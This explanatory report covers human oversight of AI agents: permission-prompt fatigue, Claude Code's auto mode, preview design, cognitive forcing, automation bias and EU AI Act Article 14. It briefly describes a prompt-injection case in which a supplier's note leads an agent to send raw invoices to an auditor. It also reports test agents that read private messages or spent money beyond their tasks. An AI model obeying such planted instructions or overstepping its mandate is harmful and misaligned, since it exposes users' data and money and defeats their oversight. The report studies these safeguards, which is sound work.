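Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

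A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the illustration with a 1% chance of a bad action, a prompt early in the session would save 34 cents on average, slightly more than it costs. After 50 prompts, it would save only 10 cents and would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded $600.

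Frequent approval prompts lower *d* because nearly all the commands they cover are harmless. Someone who has just approved 50 safe commands expects the next one to be safe too, and reading it carefully rarely changes the answer, so clicking "approve" becomes a habit.

Anthropic's test may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and the people who had already seen 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. The company also published these figures to support its decision to stop asking users by default.

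But users' own accounts suggest that fatigue is common. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

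If reviewers tire, asking them to approve actions more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewer fatigue, not an experiment. For example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session. Ten are risky, each with a 2% chance of being bad, and the other 90 each have a 0.05% chance.

- If the agent asks only about the risky ten, and the user notices 17% of bad actions, the user stops 0.034 bad actions per session on average.
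- If it asks about all 100, and the user notices 10%, the user stops 0.0245.

Ten times as many prompts would then stop over a quarter fewer bad actions.

Many people respond to frequent permission prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

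Automatic approval is also more common among experienced users. The Decoder reports on an early 2026 Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving each step and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. But people who disliked the agent had probably given up long before their 750th session, so the comparison can't show how much experience changed users' habits.

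In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A separate AI model now reviews actions that could do damage, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. This default goes in the opposite direction from the one Köbis and colleagues propose, although theirs sets who does the task and Anthropic's sets who authorises each step.

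### What a preview needs to show

Of Pochampally's 20 students, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, but they had not tried either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different prompts work.

In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each had to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

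| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

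The fullest preview spells out the consequence by telling the user that the attachment comes from the raw invoices and will go to the auditor. Compared with a short description, it raised *d* from 45% to 76% and took 17 seconds longer. At $40 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents. If there is a 1% chance of a bad action and the loss would be $200, the improvement in *d* is worth about 62 cents.

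The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and participants had good reason to be suspicious. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Spelling out the consequence added about 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence preview.

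*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, reports that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file if approved. Of the 290 reports of problems with agents and files that the paper examined, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell users what they needed to know, and another 80 involved automatic approval.

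A preview can also cover a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of people's attention, though many rejections may reflect ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, such as a preference for another design, rather than a danger the user noticed. Approving a plan also can't protect against later steps that depart from it.

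For long tasks, the timing of a check also matters. A user who checks only at the end has to find where the agent first went wrong, then wait while it redoes everything after that. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time spent confirming, finding mistakes and redoing work.

In an experiment with 48 people, tasks with these intermediate checks took 13.54% less time than tasks with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Friction can therefore save time when an early mistake would spoil later work. But Zhou and colleagues used simulated agents with built-in mistakes, so there were more mistakes to catch than there would be with a very reliable agent.

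### Permissions by type of action

Permissions set by type of action let an agent do harmless things without asking, so it prompts the user only about the rest. Practitioners already make similar distinctions. In Salerno's study, 98.1% were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

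Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions by type. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project unchecked because the user can undo those changes. The reviewing model checks most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had actually overstepped. Because it screens for danger, it might well allow a harmless email that the user would have wanted to reword.

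Letting people set their own rules may not protect them better. Yan had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

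People with their own rules blocked 40% of the seven extra actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The difference between the first two groups remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules and AI reviewer groups did not. Yan recruited some of the people with rules later and did not assign them randomly, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

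The rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when the agent asked. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the same seven actions. Yan's experiment can't establish why the rates differed. People may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger, and "never" rules had blocked some actions before anyone could refuse them at a prompt.

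Some of the extra actions may also have been welcome. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 people with rules who received a prompt about it said yes. But participants often went against their own earlier answers. In 24 of the 56 cases where someone received a prompt about an action they had said beforehand the agent should never take, they approved it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

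Narrower rules might settle more decisions in advance. For example, a user could let an agent email anyone at their company but require it to ask before writing to outsiders. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions with limits like these 3.5 times as often when the system offered suitable options. This suggests that people will use narrower permissions, but not that they will choose good ones.

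### Veto windows

Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a veto window to delegation, and Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. Neither tested the idea.

A countdown requires nothing from the user when the action is fine, but the user may miss it when the action is bad. Suppose a user would notice 17% of bad actions at an ordinary prompt but sees only half of the countdowns. They would then notice 8.5% of bad actions. If each action has a 1% chance of causing a $200 loss, a countdown saves 17 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 15 seconds of the user's attention.

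A missed countdown matters less for a private file that the user can restore than for an email, which they can't take back.

To compare veto windows fairly with confirmation requests, experimenters would need to let participants leave the screen or do other work. If participants have nothing to do except watch a countdown, veto windows will look safer than they are.

### What friction costs

The most obvious drawback of approval prompts is the time they take. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes sessions with hundreds of prompts. At 8 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly 27 minutes, not counting the time needed to get back to other work. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point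 of using a faster tool.

Waiting for a user to approve an action can delay a task more than the click itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. An agent that needs permission two minutes after its user leaves for lunch may do nothing for an hour.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This isn't a good estimate of how much prompts reduce productivity, because the most enthusiastic users may have adopted auto mode first and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value.

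Too much friction can make people want to do the task themselves. A participant in Zhou's preliminary study said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Someone could conclude this simply because supervising the agent takes as long as doing the work, without distrusting AI or valuing control. This is one person's comment, and there is much better evidence that people switch off prompts than that they abandon agents altogether.

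Some users keep friction only where they think it matters. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual review for work that touches other teams. He makes much the same distinction as the students who wanted to approve an email but not a file search.

People also lose some of the AI's benefits when friction leads them to refuse actions they should have allowed. With the fullest preview, Hossain's participants refused 14% of legitimate actions, compared with 8% when they saw only a short description, although the difference may be due to chance. "Never" rules in Yan's experiment blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The bargainers who ignored or reduced an AI's good offers also gave up gains, and a veto window would let them keep doing so.

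The rule for confirmations can include these mistaken refusals. If *f* is the chance of refusing a good action and *G* is what the user loses by refusing it, a confirmation is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

Suppose the user wrongly refuses 2% of good actions and loses $5 each time. With *p* at 1%, *L* at $200 and *c* at $0.30, these refusals add about 10 cents to the cost of each prompt and raise the required *d* from 15% to 20%. If each one loses $50 instead, because the AI is much better than the user, the user would have to notice about 65% of bad actions for the prompt to be worth its cost.

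## Making human review effective

A reviewer can err by accepting a bad AI output or by rejecting a good one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* therefore calls reliance appropriate only if people use the AI's help when it is good and refuse it when it is bad. A remedy for automation bias has to help reviewers reject bad outputs without leading them to reject good ones.

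### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think about a decision while they are making it. Doctors were the first to use them, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced them as a way to stop people relying too much on AI.

In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals. They had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence figure. Others had no AI, or used one of three forcing designs:

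- They answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the recommendation to appear.
- They saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient.

| What participants saw | All questions | AI wrong | AI right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Recommendation immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
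| A forcing design | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers and reduced the share of people who followed the bad recommendation from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ reliably from one another.

The last column follows from the other two, because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. For the forcing designs, for example,

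(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing people to think therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, so people did no better overall. With the same gains and losses, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing people to think about every output from a very reliable AI makes sense only when the AI's mistakes are unusually serious.

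Participants disliked the forcing designs less than the paper's summary suggests. They rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for designs without forcing. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

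Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, success on the whole task, including choosing a replacement, rose from 2% to 11% for people who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% for the rest. Both groups gained about 20 percentage points on finding the ingredient to remove.

The freelancer whose agent prepared a $4,800 invoice would answer first by adding up the time sheet before opening the invoice. The $500 difference would then be hard to miss. But the freelancer would have done much of the job by hand, using the agent's total as a check, so this design suits tasks where avoiding a mistake matters more than saving time.

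### Later tests of forcing

Forcing hasn't worked in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing and second opinions among the remedies with positive effects, but reports that several other remedies had no effect or made reliance worse.

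Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

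One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which the researchers used to check whether each participant had identified the planted error or correctly found no problem.

People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question (*p* = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from people who just clicked "Proceed". These results don't fully support the paper's summary, which presents the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how often they rejected sound drafts, so there is no clear sign that the questions made people reject more drafts regardless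 of quality.

The result is harder to interpret because a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions question worst and the what-if question best. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although the raw results show the reverse. This pattern would appear if someone had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If the codes were swapped, the assumptions question roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question; otherwise, it more than halved them.

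Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though those who answered it accepted more faulty drafts. Asking reviewers which tool they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Seeing an explanation of the AI's reasoning might help a reviewer spot where it went wrong, but people can also treat the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without reading it closely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Clickable sources worked better, helping people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

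Longer analysis doesn't necessarily help either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used an AI model's recommendations to predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some also saw analyses written by a language model, all at once or one after another. The analyses didn't significantly change how accurate people were, how often they followed bad recommendations or how often they rejected good ones.

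The effort needed to check an answer may explain why results differ. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that links each charge on the freelancer's invoice to a line in the time sheet would make the extra $500 easy to find. The freelancer would still have to do all the adding up after reading a paragraph about how the agent calculates invoices.

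### Training and displayed uncertainty

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measures how much automation bias can remain after training. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, took a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, then diagnosed six written cases. For half of the physicians, ChatGPT's optional recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

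Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points each. The effect of reading a bad recommendation may be larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

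All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Older research on training doctors to notice their own biases has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which trained mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors, and another study in which teaching medical students forcing strategies made no difference. The successful trial used cases designed to test for particular errors, so its participants may have known what to look for. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omissions.

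Showing how uncertain an answer is may work better, because reviewers can then see which outputs deserve their attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, so the study tested whether physicians would reject bad advice and still use good advice. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating supplied by three other AI models.

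Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher across the six cases. They probably didn't improve just by rejecting more advice, because they would have lost points on the three cases with good recommendations. But the experiment combined two cues, so we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed. The other models may also be better at spotting errors that researchers insert than errors that AI makes on its own, since similar models could make the same mistakes.

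A model's answers can also include warnings that they may be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. In Buçinca's experiment, a confidence figure made no reliable difference. Such signals help reviewers choose which output to check only if they appear more often beside wrong answers than right ones, so putting the same warning on everything doesn't help.

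### Planted errors and work without AI

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the work they review. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with education experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

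These studies planted errors only to measure reviewers. Planting errors might also keep people alert, because it makes mistakes common enough to be worth looking for. In the Wharton example, keeping people checking a very reliable AI requires a bonus of $100 per mistake caught. Planting a mistake in one output in 20 would cut that bonus to about $2.

The best evidence that planting errors and giving reviewers feedback might work is indirect. The programmers in Dissanayake's study did better after feedback on earlier tasks, but practice may have helped them too. A proper test would give planted errors and feedback to a random half of reviewers, then compare how both halves handle real errors and correct outputs. Before the work reached a customer, the employer would also have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

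Having staff regularly work without AI is an even less tested remedy. The argument for it is that people lose skill and persistence when they stop practising, and a reviewer who can no longer do a task will struggle to judge it. It also shows an employer how well its staff would do without the AI.

The loss of accuracy when reviewers do some cases alone is easier to estimate than the benefit. If they did one case in ten alone, with the accuracy rates from Buçinca's experiment, they would get 42% of those cases right instead of 57%, which would lower their overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the other nine cases would have to rise by about 1.7 points to make up for this. That gain can't be assumed, because Liu's experiments showed a decline after people lost AI help but did not show a recovery after they practised without it.

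### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The Legal 500 briefing *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement among the areas covered, along with AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that helps a student write emails would normally fall outside these rules.

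The duty begins with the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

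- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14's requirement that providers help people stay aware of automation bias is weaker than it may look. Qazi's physicians and the 44 in the earlier trial had all had AI training, and faulty recommendations still misled many of the 44. The general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is stronger, because a provider could hardly claim to meet it if reviewers missed most planted errors. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require testing with planted errors.

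The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

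None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the oversight requirements themselves alone but postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
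| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row gives a final deadline for older systems, since a new system for a public authority has to comply from the date for its type. According to Legal 500, the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. The same regulation also relaxed companies' general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

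### Can required review legitimise a bad system?

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that it can make an AI system look acceptable without improving its decisions. A lender could tell rejected applicants that a person had reviewed their case, even if that person approved nearly everything the AI recommended. The reviewer could also take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Bainbridge similarly called it an "impossible task" to supervise a computer that decides better than its operator.

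Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong, and a reviewer performs like the experts who checked the ratings of teaching videos. The reviewer would catch 22 of the mistakes and object to 95 of the 950 correct decisions. If they overturned every decision they objected to, the lender would end up with

(50 − 22) + 95 = 123

wrong decisions instead of 50. At these rates, overturning decisions does more harm than good unless the AI is wrong more than about 19% of the time. A real loan officer might object to fewer correct decisions, but the example shows that a reviewer can catch almost half of an AI's mistakes and still make the results worse.

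Defenders of human review argue that it fails when organisations do it badly, and that it can work if reviewers have authority, time and competence. In the loan example, the lender could treat each objection as a reason to investigate instead of a final decision, which would give the reviewer 117 cases to examine closely. If the investigations always reached the right answer, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 50 to 28. At 20 minutes per case, this would take 39 hours, so a review done in one afternoon would be a formality.

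There is some evidence for each part of the reply. Experience gave the radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, which supports the case for competence. The programmers who caught silent defects also took longer, though partly because they made repairs. Authority matters because catching a mistake achieves nothing if the reviewer can't change the decision. A reviewer who has to justify every override but no approvals also has a strong incentive to approve.

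The AI Act explicitly requires reviewers to have competence and authority. It doesn't mention enough time for each case, though "necessary support" could reasonably include it. A deployer could appoint a qualified reviewer with the power to override the system but assign too many cases to review carefully, such as 400 a day.

The critics are right that requiring a human reviewer doesn't show that decisions improve. Their argument is a weaker case for removing people altogether, because review can serve other purposes, such as giving a rejected applicant someone to appeal to. But an organisation that claims review makes its decisions more accurate should be able to show it. It could compare the AI's decisions with the final ones on a sample of cases where it knows the right answer, and report both the mistakes reviewers fixed and the ones they introduced.

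### What a wish to do the task oneself adds

People who prefer to do a task themselves might be more motivated reviewers. They may care more about the result, and they may not mind working out their own answer before seeing the AI's, which many reviewers would consider wasted effort. If so, an employer could assign them the cases where answering first is most worthwhile.

Buçinca's experiment gives a hint of this, since people who were less keen to use their version of the system did better when the AI was wrong. But they also did better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which suggests that they were more capable or careful in general, not that disliking the system made them suspicious of its mistakes. Some may also have liked it less because they had noticed those mistakes. Being less keen on a particular system also doesn't mean wanting to work alone. On average, participants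 rated working without AI as harder and were less keen to do it often.

People who enjoy a task still need the knowledge to review it. A freelancer who loves doing their own invoices will miss a $500 overcharge if they don't know which hours the client agreed to pay for. They might also reject a correct invoice because it isn't laid out the way they would have done it. To test whether people who prefer to do a task themselves are better reviewers, experimenters could ask participants about their preference, then give everyone the same mix of correct and faulty outputs. Those who prefer to do the task themselves would be better reviewers only if they caught more faults without rejecting many more correct outputs.
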